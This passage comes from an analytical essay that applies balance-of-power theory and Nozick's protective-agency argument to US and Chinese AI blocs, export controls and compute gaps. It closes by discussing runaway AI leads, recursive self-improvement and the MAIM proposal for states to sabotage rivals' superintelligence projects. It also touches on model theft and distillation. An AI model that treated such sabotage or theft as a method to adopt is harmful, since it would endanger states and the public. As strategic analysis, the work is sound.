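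Making strength more decisive does not necessarily make the balance more stable. If α is 5, the middle agency no longer gains from an alliance with the strongest, but it can attack the strongest by itself. The weakest then has an 11 per cent chance of taking everything if it stays out and a 14 per cent chance if it joins the attacker, so it joins. The middle agency's chance of taking everything is about 75 per cent. Polborn and Polborn conclude that most divisions of power among three parties are unstable. The exceptions require substantial differences in strength and a moderate value of α.

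The model's historical examples come from struggles within a single government. In 36 BC Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three men who ruled Rome, and Mark Antony did not intervene. Octavian later defeated Antony. Members of a ruling committee may be easier to remove than states, which have territory and populations, so the model probably overstates how quickly an international balance would collapse. In the model, the parties also can't pay each other to keep the peace, and they compare attacking now with lasting peace, ignoring the chance that another party will attack later.

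Motin (2024) found more balancing between states. From three historical cases in the eastern Mediterranean and East Asia, he concludes that the two weaker of three powers usually ally against the strongest, but that when one power suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it. In one of the cases, China's Three Kingdoms, Shu and Wu allied against the stronger Wei for decades. This delayed unification, but Wei conquered Shu in 263, and Wei's successor, Jin, unified China by conquering Wu in 280.

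A coalition faces the commitment problem too. When α is 2, the two weaker agencies together have a 69 per cent chance of beating the strongest if the three agencies' strengths are 40, 35 and 25, but only a 40 per cent chance if they are 55, 25 and 20. If the weaker agencies expect the strongest to grow this much, they have a reason to attack before it has more than half the total strength. But the weakest still has to worry about what its partner will do after they win. It can more easily join a defensive alliance that leaves the strongest agency intact, but such an alliance can't reliably protect its members once that agency is stronger than all of them combined.

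### Two powers or several

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether the world is more stable with two great powers or several. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought two were more stable, because each can watch the other closely and match its growth without depending on allies who may desert it. When there are several powers, each may leave the others to resist an aggressor or misjudge who will fight on which side. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz contrasts his theory with the older view of Hans Morgenthau, who thought that statesmen always strive for more power as an end in itself. If governments mainly want security, two of them can leave each other alone once each is safe.

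Karl Deutsch and David Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), argued that a balance among several powers is more stable than a balance between two. Two powers have one relationship between them, three have three, and five have ten. With more relationships, two countries that quarrel over one matter are more likely to need each other on another. Each power also has to divide its attention, so one of five equal powers can give each rival, on average, only a quarter of the attention it would give a single enemy. Nor does it need to assume that every new weapon a rival builds is meant for use against it.

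But Deutsch and Singer concluded that a balance of several powers destroys itself in the long run, though more slowly than a world tightly divided between two blocs. They hoped that having more powers would leave time to find a more dependable basis for order, especially if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

The Cold War is only weak evidence for Waltz. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but this is a single case, and nuclear weapons may explain the peace better than the number of powers does. By Powell's reasoning, a war that would destroy most of what the two sides are competing for is rarely worth starting, even when one side is declining.

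Later research has not settled the dispute. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* examined wars from 1816 to 1992 and found initial support for the idea that wars last longer, on average, when there are more great powers. *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009) attributes the inconsistent results of earlier studies to the lack of a common way to define and measure the distribution of power. The political scientist Edward Mansfield measured how unequal the powers were instead of counting them. He found that war was most common at intermediate levels of inequality and less common when power was widely spread or when one state held most of it.

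Theoretical work is just as divided. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner showed that a system with any number of powers from two to five can be stable, and that three is, in one well-defined sense, the most stable number. Polborn and Polborn, however, find that three is usually unstable. The number of powers is a poor guide by itself because stability depends heavily on how reliably the stronger side wins and on what happens to the loser. Mansfield's result at least suggests that the most dangerous time may be the shift from a fairly equal balance to dominance by one power.

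### Nozick's matrix and the temptation to obstruct

Nozick considered the morality of this transition in chapter 6 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He had argued that people may protect themselves against unreliable methods of justice. He worried that the same appeal to self-defence might also justify a dominant agency in forbidding people to join a competitor that could overtake it, or in stopping weaker agencies from uniting against it. It might even justify someone who feared the first agency in forbidding others to found one.

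Nozick set out the temptation in a matrix. The simplified version described earlier assumed that anyone who joined an agency would also try to stop the other person from joining a different one. In the full version, a person can also join without trying to restrict the other's choice. These are the payoffs if both join, with the first person's listed first.

| | Second person leaves the first free | Second person obstructs the first |
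|---|---|---|
| First person leaves the second free | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| First person obstructs the second | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |

Obstruction raises a person's payoff from 5 to 6 if the other leaves them free, and from 4 to 5 if the other obstructs. If the other person joins no agency, joining brings 10 with or without obstruction. So without moral restraint both will obstruct. Nozick told readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously, and they leave out any loss from mutual obstruction, since two people who obstruct each other end up with the same 5 as two who don't. If obstructing took half a unit from whoever did it, both would still obstruct, and each would end up with 4.5. They would then be in much the same position as two agencies in an arms race.

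One might object that it is unfair to forbid others to do what you are doing yourself. Nozick considered the reply that each person can be surer of their own peaceful intentions than of anyone else's, but he admitted that the argument becomes "very messy" here. If the reply succeeded, both people could use it, and each would be justified in trying to stop the other. Nozick therefore looked for something that made obstruction wrong in itself.

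### A growing rival and a device already set to be used

Nozick drew a comparison with the usual doctrine of war, under which a country may attack first if its enemy is about to strike or has announced that it will strike once it is ready. It may not attack merely because another country is growing stronger and might strike later.

Nozick used a thought experiment to argue that the difference between the two kinds of case is not that an attack is more likely in the first. Suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that country Y, which is arming, will attack country X within ten years. Now suppose that Y has a new device with a 20 per cent chance of conquering X and an 80 per cent chance of doing nothing. Y is committed to using it within a week, and the countdown has begun. Nozick thought that X would be justified in attacking to stop the device but not to stop Y from arming, although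 the risk is the same. He thought X could act in self-defence even if the device had only a 2.5 per cent chance of conquering it.

Nozick explained the difference by whether Y must still decide to do wrong. Once the countdown has started, the harm needs no new decision by Y, whereas a country that is only arming must make a further major decision to do wrong, which it may never make. His tentative principle is that nobody may forbid an action that would be harmless without such a decision, unless the action is part of a plan to do the wrong. Stricter versions would allow people to forbid only the last wrong decision, or only the passing of the last point at which it can be reversed. He did not choose between them, because even the version that allows the most prohibition protects people who join a rival agency or strengthen their own.

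The principle is attractive because a government that would never abuse its new strength has done nothing wrong by growing, and a preventive attack would kill its citizens for a decision it was never going to make. Without some such rule, every agency could justify attacking any growing competitor.

But the principle gives odd results when the probabilities differ. Suppose Y's growth makes it 90 per cent likely that Y will later conquer X, by a free decision of Y's government. The principle requires X to wait, although it would allow X to attack to stop a device with a 2.5 per cent chance of success. Y could also exploit the principle by preparing everything for an attack but leaving the final order formally undecided. The exception for plans helps X only if it can prove what Y intends. If Y instead built weapons that would attack automatically once they were strong enough, X could act at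 once. The principle therefore gives more protection to a ruler who keeps his options open than to one who commits himself early.

Nozick himself raised the most serious objection, which is that if Y's growth succeeds, X may be too weak to resist by the time it is entitled to act. He replied only that it is "not absurd" to hold that X must still refrain if Y has good, non-aggressive reasons for growing and has not committed itself to any wrong. His principle depends on when the attacker makes its last decision, not on when the victim has its last chance to resist. If that chance comes before the decision, a right of self-defence that begins with the decision may do little to protect the victim.

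### What a declining agency may do and what it would do

Fearon's model therefore predicts war in cases where Nozick forbids it. In the two-year example, B attacks because A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7. A has not attacked or planned an attack, and any harm to B depends on what A decides next year, so Nozick would require B to wait and accept at most 1.2 instead of 1.3. If A's chance would rise to 0.8 instead, B would lose at least 0.2 by waiting, rather than 0.1. A declining agency therefore loses more by obeying Nozick's principle when its position is worsening faster.

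B also has a weaker complaint than a country threatened with conquest, because it fears a worse bargain, which need not violate its rights. If A merely charges more for something it owns, as an oil producer with fewer competitors might, its further decision to do so is not wrongful. If A gets its way by threatening force against B's clients, the threat is wrong, but B may respond only when A makes the threat or commits itself to making it.

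Under Nozick's principle, a weaker agency may still protect itself by arming, forming alliances and making agreements with its rivals. Uniting against a dominant agency is not wrong in itself, so the dominant agency may not forbid it. Agencies with strengths of 35 and 25 may therefore promise to defend each other against one with 40, but they may not attack it to keep it from reaching 55, even if their alliance will be useless once it does.

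Nozick's account of how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights assumes that people would generally do what they are morally required to do. But a purely self-interested agency that saw its clients leaving might start a war while it still had a reasonable chance of winning. A dominant agency could still emerge, but from a war that violated people's rights. The weaker agency may accept its decline if clients leave slowly, but Nozick's "declining spiral" speeds up.

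Moral restraint may also encourage the growth that threatens the balance. In the example, the threat of a preventive attack gives A a reason to stop at 0.6. If A knows that B will never attack first, it can rise to 0.7 and take 0.8 of next year's prize instead of 0.7. Any plan to deter a rival's growth by threatening to attack it or sabotage its AI projects relies on a threat that Nozick's principle would forbid B to carry out. B could still restrain A's growth by other means, such as offering to limit its own strength in return, but only if each could verify what the other was doing and neither could quickly reverse the agreement.

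## Are the United States and China forming separate AI spheres?

The United States and China are each building an AI bloc, a group of countries that depend on one leading power's chips, models and rules. Trade in hardware is splitting between the blocs, but software still moves easily between them, and one country has joined both. Neither power governs the other countries in its bloc, and so far the blocs look more like suppliers competing for customers than like two of Nozick's protective agencies ruling neighbouring territories.

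### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched the American bloc, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies that AI depends on, including critical minerals, energy, semiconductors and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the first seven countries to sign its declaration as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and by August the declaration had 25 signatories.

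Signing Pax Silica commits a government to very little. The Commission described its commitment as working with global partners to advance AI and supply chain security. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are missing. Thirty-five countries have signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

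In November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The ten signatories were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They agreed to set up five working groups but accepted no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026).

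The pressure to stay loyal comes mostly from outside these documents. The United States can refuse an export licence for advanced chips, and several of its partners control other steps in making them. Some observers therefore call Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The State Department, however, has always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors. A government that fears losing its supply of chips has good reason to act like a committed member even if it has promised almost nothing.

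### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. State media such as CGTN (2026) present it as an answer to poorer countries' calls for a fairer share of the technology. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote international cooperation and global governance on AI and help the technology develop beneficially, safely and fairly.

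The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organisation include 12 countries in Asia and ten in Africa, along with Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela in Latin America and Belarus, Russia and Serbia in Europe (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said then that China was still working to get the organisation running.

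Members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation take on few duties. The agreement covers the organisation's purposes, structure, membership and decision-making. Joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary limits on its AI development, according to a Chinese state television report carried in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The organisation's priorities are training and technical cooperation for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations' role in governing the technology.

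WAICO therefore has the firmer legal form, with a treaty to ratify, but leaves its members free to work with anyone. Pax Silica rests on a loose declaration, but the United States, which leads it, can withhold hardware that members cannot easily get elsewhere. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, suggested in Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report, that the approaches differ because Washington already has a powerful network of allies, while Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition. If so, China's openness may be partly due to its weaker position, and China could become more demanding if its hardware were as sought after as America's.

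### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people with critical minerals and cheap electricity, is the best test of whether the blocs exclude each other. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. In October, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that no other Pax Silica signatory belonged to WAICO.

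American companies supply most of what Kazakhstan needs to run AI. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips. Firebird, an American data-centre developer, has signed agreements to help build a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. Madiyev says it will hold 100,000 Nvidia processors, at a planned cost of $10 billion. China also supplies parts of several layers of the country's AI systems. Kazakh officials told the Associated Press that Chinese direct investment of all kinds reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Kazakhstan also hopes that WAICO will give it a say in regional and global standards. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, said of choosing between the United States and China, "We don't want this binary choice."

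The State Department takes a stricter view. It told the Associated Press that it could not trust a Pax Silica partner that was also "substantively engaging" in projects built on a rival vision of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The word "substantively" lets Washington decide what counts, so membership need not be exclusive in practice. Washington could tolerate a country that signs the Shanghai agreement and attends meetings, and object only when that country adopts Chinese technical standards or buys Chinese chips for its government.

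*Pax Silica или WAICO*, by Azattyq Asia, a Russian-language service of Radio Free Europe, says that Kazakhstan has reportedly been asked to choose between the two. Yet Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (9 November 2026) still describes partnerships with both sides. The American projects have also continued. On 2 October, more than two months after Kazakhstan joined WAICO, two Kazakh telecoms companies and Firebird's local company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did most members of Pax Silica, so its absence is not evidence that it was punished.

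The United States has thus announced that the blocs are exclusive, but it has not yet visibly penalized Kazakhstan for joining both. Of the 25 signatories of Pax Silica, 24 have stayed out of WAICO. Many of them are American allies that might have stayed out even without the threat, so their absence is weak evidence that it works. Kazakhstan's choice over the next year or two will be better evidence.

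### Export licences in place of distance

In Boulding's model, a border between two powers holds because force weakens with distance. An AI model running in Shanghai can answer a question from Astana or Lisbon within seconds, so something other than distance has to keep the blocs apart. Export controls on chips come closest to doing this, because they make it more expensive to get computing power across a political border, whatever the distance.

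*The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (García-Herrero, 2026), an economist's commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, mainly argues that governments can restrict access to hardware but not to software. The internet and the telephone system were never divided at their base, because a network gains value as it reaches more people. AI might not follow this pattern, since a single actor can control some of its layers. Advanced chips, the lithography machines that print their circuits, and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data all come from a few suppliers, and officials can count these products and stop them at a border.

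American export licensing can hold up even friendly countries' projects. Kazakhstan had to delay its first national supercomputer while it waited for a licence. A Chinese company seeking the most advanced chips faces a much higher barrier, because Washington may refuse the licence altogether.

But a Chinese developer could use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. It could rent them in a data centre in a third country, train a model on them over the internet and download the result. A control only on shipping chips to China would not prevent this. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

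The rule shifts the restriction from where a chip is installed to who uses it, which makes it harder to enforce. A customs officer can inspect a crate, but only the data centre's operator can easily see who is renting its machines, and a Chinese developer might rent them through a company registered elsewhere. García-Herrero's distinction holds for the chips themselves, but less well for their computing power, which operators can sell across a border as easily as software.

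### Data centres and national law

A data centre's location still matters because the host country's government controls the site and can cut off the electricity, order a search or seize the machines. Once 100,000 processors are running at Ekibastuz, the United States will need Kazakhstan's cooperation or an act of force to take them back. But it can withhold spare parts, technical support and the next generation of chips, so its influence will grow as the equipment ages.

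National law creates other barriers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many AI services offered to the public to pass a security assessment, and they let regulators block foreign services that do not comply. A chatbot can therefore be unavailable in China even if it would technically work over the Chinese internet. The law protects the home market from all foreign companies in the same way, wherever they are based.

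The other members of the blocs also make their own rules. Kazakhstan's AI law came into force in January 2026, before the country joined either bloc. The EU belongs to Pax Silica but applies its own AI Act to American developers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. The blocs are therefore not single legal territories. A developer with US approval can't expect to operate freely in Europe, and neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has a court that could overrule a member's law.

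### How models cross the border

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Kazakhstan's two main models for the Kazakh language, KazLLM and Sherkala, are built on weights published by the American company Meta. Meta cannot recall the copies, so Kazakh researchers can keep using them whatever the US government thinks of WAICO. Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are also open-weight, and people inside the American bloc already download and run them.

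A ban on such models would be hard to enforce, because officials would have to check what every developer and company was running. Governments could still ban them from their own offices and from large firms that undergo regular audits. That might protect sensitive work, but it would not keep Chinese software out of a country.

Developers can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, they send a stronger model many questions, collect its answers and train another model to produce similar ones. The second model can learn much about how the first solves problems. US officials and AI companies have accused China of doing this on a large scale with leading American models, and Beijing has rejected the accusation. Distillation is hard to detect because the questions can look like those of ordinary customers and developers can spread them over many accounts.

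García-Herrero concludes that hardware will probably divide more sharply than software. This is convincing for models that developers have already published, but developers can restrict access to new ones. They can stop publishing weights, or keep their best models for internal use so that outsiders have no answers to distil. Running a downloaded model also takes chips, and serving a large model to millions of users takes a great many. A country cut off from advanced hardware might have a good model but be able to offer it to only a small part of its population.

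The United States and China can both gain customers by publishing model weights, but because software is easy to copy, the country with the better models has more to lose if its rival learns from them. This helps explain why the Associated Press describes other countries as choosing between the most advanced American chips and technologies and China's more affordable, open-source systems. China can spread its models widely even though it has few chips to spare.

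### How far apart the two sides are

China has far less compute than the United States, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. The main obstacle for China is chips, since Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Energy is less of a problem because China has plenty.

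This comparison covers only the largest site in each country, so it does not measure total compute. A country with many medium-sized data centres could have more capacity than its largest site suggests. But developers train their largest models on big, closely connected clusters, so the difference between the largest sites matters directly for that training.

In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is good evidence that China can answer users' questions on its own hardware, but it doesn't show that China can train the next generation of models without Nvidia, because training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks.

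China trails the United States by less in models than in data centres. In December 2026 the strongest public models were American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models were some months behind, though they were the best open-weight models in the world. Efficient engineering may partly explain why the gap in models is smaller. Distillation and rented Nvidia chips probably help explain it too, since both let Chinese developers benefit from computing power that China does not have.

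If so, the gap between the models could widen as the United States closes these routes. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The figure is only a rough guide, because the sources are anonymous and Moonshot has an interest in how people see the controls, but it suggests that access to hardware still limits how quickly China can follow.

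The difference in hardware also determines how seriously other countries must take an American threat to cut them off. Suppose that American chips are worth 10 a year to a country and WAICO membership is worth 2. If the country leaves WAICO, it keeps 10. If it stays in both blocs, it gets 12 unless the United States cuts it off, in which case it keeps only its WAICO membership and whatever chips China can supply. The table shows the highest chance of being cut off that the country would accept if it cares only about the average result.

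| Value of the Chinese chips it could get instead | Loss if the United States cuts it off | Highest risk of being cut off worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 40% |
| 8 | 2 | 100% |

With no Chinese substitute, the country should leave WAICO if it thinks the chance of losing American chips is above one in five. If Chinese chips could replace half the value of the American ones, it could stay at a risk of up to two in five. In the bottom row, even certain exclusion would leave the country no worse off than leaving WAICO would. American exclusivity therefore depends on China being unable to export many good chips, and would weaken as Huawei's production grew.

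The United States also has something to lose from carrying out the threat. Cutting off Kazakhstan would endanger sales of Nvidia chips and access to critical minerals, and push the country towards China. Chan calls the states between the two powers "swing countries". Their bargaining power comes from this mutual dependence, and they would lose most of it if one power no longer cared which side they joined.

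### How close this is to territorial division

Nozick's second case, in which each agency prevails in its own territory, already describes the United States and China within their own borders. This was true long before Pax Silica and WAICO, and neither bloc has made its leading country dominant in the other members' territory.

Neither the United States nor China claims sole authority over force in the countries it supplies. If two companies in Kazakhstan quarrel over a data centre, a Kazakh court can hear the case and Kazakh police can enforce the judgment, whether the chips came from Nvidia or Huawei. The United States can punish Kazakhstan by withholding chips, but it does not decide who may use force there. Nozick's agencies sold protection, which they backed by being able to win fights. A supplier of chips or models has a different kind of power, even over customers who can't do without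 it.

American security guarantees make part of Pax Silica more like one of Nozick's protective agencies. The United States has promised to help defend Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom, so these countries' main supplier of AI is also a military protector. But they keep their own armies and courts, and the guarantees are decades older than the bloc. Singapore, India and the EU as a body have no comparable treaty with the United States, and WAICO offers no protection against attack.

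The two countries' customers also overlap. A company in Singapore can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, and Kazakhstan combines American hardware with Chinese investment. Nozick expected agencies with intermingled clients to need a shared court if they were about equally strong. The United States has far more compute than China, so it may see little reason to accept such a court while it can restrict China's supplies.

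Dependence could still turn into something closer to rule. If a country's tax offices, hospitals and army all relied on one foreign power's AI, that power might get its way by threatening to switch the service off, without sending soldiers or claiming legal authority. How much it could demand would depend on what the country owned. If the country rented a model through a foreign company's servers, the service could stop the same day. If it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the model would keep working after the supplier broke off relations, at least until the chips wore out or fell too far behind. Kazakhstan will be somewhere between these cases. Its supercomputers and Kazakh-language models give it some independence, but it has also agreed to let Google Cloud run part of its network from Astana, and it will need a supplier for new chips.

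## Could two AI blocs stay in balance if one pulled ahead?

Two AI blocs could stay in balance after one pulled ahead if the lead stayed small, if the trailing bloc could keep copying the leader, or if nuclear weapons still protected it from conquest. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that because AI can speed up AI research, a small lead might grow by itself into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overrule all rivals. If he was right, separate American and Chinese spheres would eventually give way to a single dominant power.

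Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several kinds of feedback in AI progress. AI systems help people write software and design chips, which are then used to build better AI systems, and the success of these systems attracts more investment. AI systems can also copy themselves, so one that matched a good human researcher could soon do the work of thousands. They add that sceptics expect slower progress, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

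### Steady and accelerating growth

Suppose two blocs start level, and one doubles its capability every 9 months while the other doubles every 12. After three years the first has 16 times its starting capability and the second has 8 times, so the first is twice as capable as the second. It is four times as capable after six years and about ten times as capable after ten. If both blocs double every 9 months but one is six months behind, the trailing bloc always has 63 per cent of the leader's capability.

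The same delay matters more if greater capability speeds up growth. Suppose a bloc's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, so doubling its capability doubles that rate. If the leader starts at 1 and first doubles after 12 months, its capability after t months is 24/(24 − t). A trailing bloc on the same path six months later has a capability of 24/(30 − t). The ratio of the leader's capability to the trailing bloc's is therefore 1 + 6/(24 − t).

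| Months | Leader | Trailing bloc | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.6 | 9 |

The trailing bloc is six months behind in every row, and nobody has attacked it or restricted its supplies. The ratio still takes 18 months to rise from 1.25 to 2, then just over five months to reach 9. A government that waited to act until its rival was three times as capable would have about ten weeks before the ratio reached 9.

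The formula makes the leader's capability infinite at 24 months, which is impossible. Shortages of chips and electricity, and the time experiments take, would slow growth before then. If the leader levelled off at month 18, the trailing bloc would catch up six months later. It would also catch up eventually if the leader levelled off at 32, unless the leader used the interval to stop it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a leader could interfere with its rivals' AI development while it built up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. It might not need to interfere. Forethought, a research organisation, asked in 2025 whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

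Growth in AI capability need not accelerate. If each advance is enough harder than the last to hold growth to one unit a month, a bloc with 12 units is twice as capable as a rival six months behind it, but only about 11% more capable once it has 60 units and the rival has 54. The runaway-lead argument therefore depends on whether AI speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty slows it down.

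### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

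Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements may be true. If each new model takes more research than the last, AI may be doing the extra work and so keeping progress steady. The October report is better evidence because it gives figures, while an executive has commercial reasons to sound optimistic. But the report covers only one company, and the situation may have changed since then.

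Human work can also limit the speed of a largely automated laboratory. If people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most five times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. The largest acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, so steady progress now is only weak evidence of how fast research would go once they are automated.

Forecasters disagree about when this might happen. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil still gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert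 before 2029, which is a high probability for a government whose independence might depend on the outcome.

The trailing bloc has so far stayed within months of the leader. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025, and in December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. This counts against a runaway lead up to now. But the table shows that a constant delay does not guarantee a constant ratio. The comparison also covers only published models, and a developer can use a stronger one internally for months before anyone outside can measure it.

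Theft could shorten the delay. In the example, a trailing bloc that stole the leader's model in month 21 would jump from 2.7 to 8. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. China would still need chips to run the model, and with a fifth of the leader's compute it could run only a fifth as many copies. Stealing models helps less as AI does more of the research, because the number of copies then matters as much as their quality.

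### Deterrence by sabotage

A trailing government that believes in the runaway lead has a reason to stop its rival early, since the commitment problem makes any promise of later restraint hard to believe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying.

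The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on disrupting a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They dismiss the objection that a victim might not know who sabotaged it, because the project fails either way. They hope only to gain some years for governments to build a more dependable system.

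Hendrycks and colleagues expected something like MAIM to arise by default and wanted governments to make it more stable. To estimate how likely it was to arise, Delaney divided the argument into three steps, treating the United States as the leader.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
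| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. Estimates of 80 per cent at each step would raise the result to 51 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that a plan can probably fail even if each step is more likely than not to succeed.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a stable standoff requires that each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. Both sides also need to know roughly what would provoke an attack, and to keep an attack from growing into a war.

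### What a rival can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can judge each other's progress well enough. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms leave little trace. The Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model, R1, that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Research also goes on in many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough may come faster than an intelligence agency can interpret it. Spying also causes trouble, because an agent who learns how advanced a project is may learn how to copy it.

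Arnold fears both missed threats and false alarms. A government might mistake a rival's stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the rival is only planning a national cloud service. False alarms can be common even if intelligence gathering is good. Suppose 10 of 200 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and a government identifies 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It will flag 9 real bids and 19 harmless projects, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false.

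Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the problem, but false alarms have more serious consequences when governments are expected to act on suspicion. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections of data centres and other checks to reduce mistakes, and they think the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept these checks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but gets them only if the threat already works.

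### A threshold without a clear edge

The main threshold for sabotage under MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development. They distinguish it from present research, in which AI only assists. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were engineering the next generation without human help.

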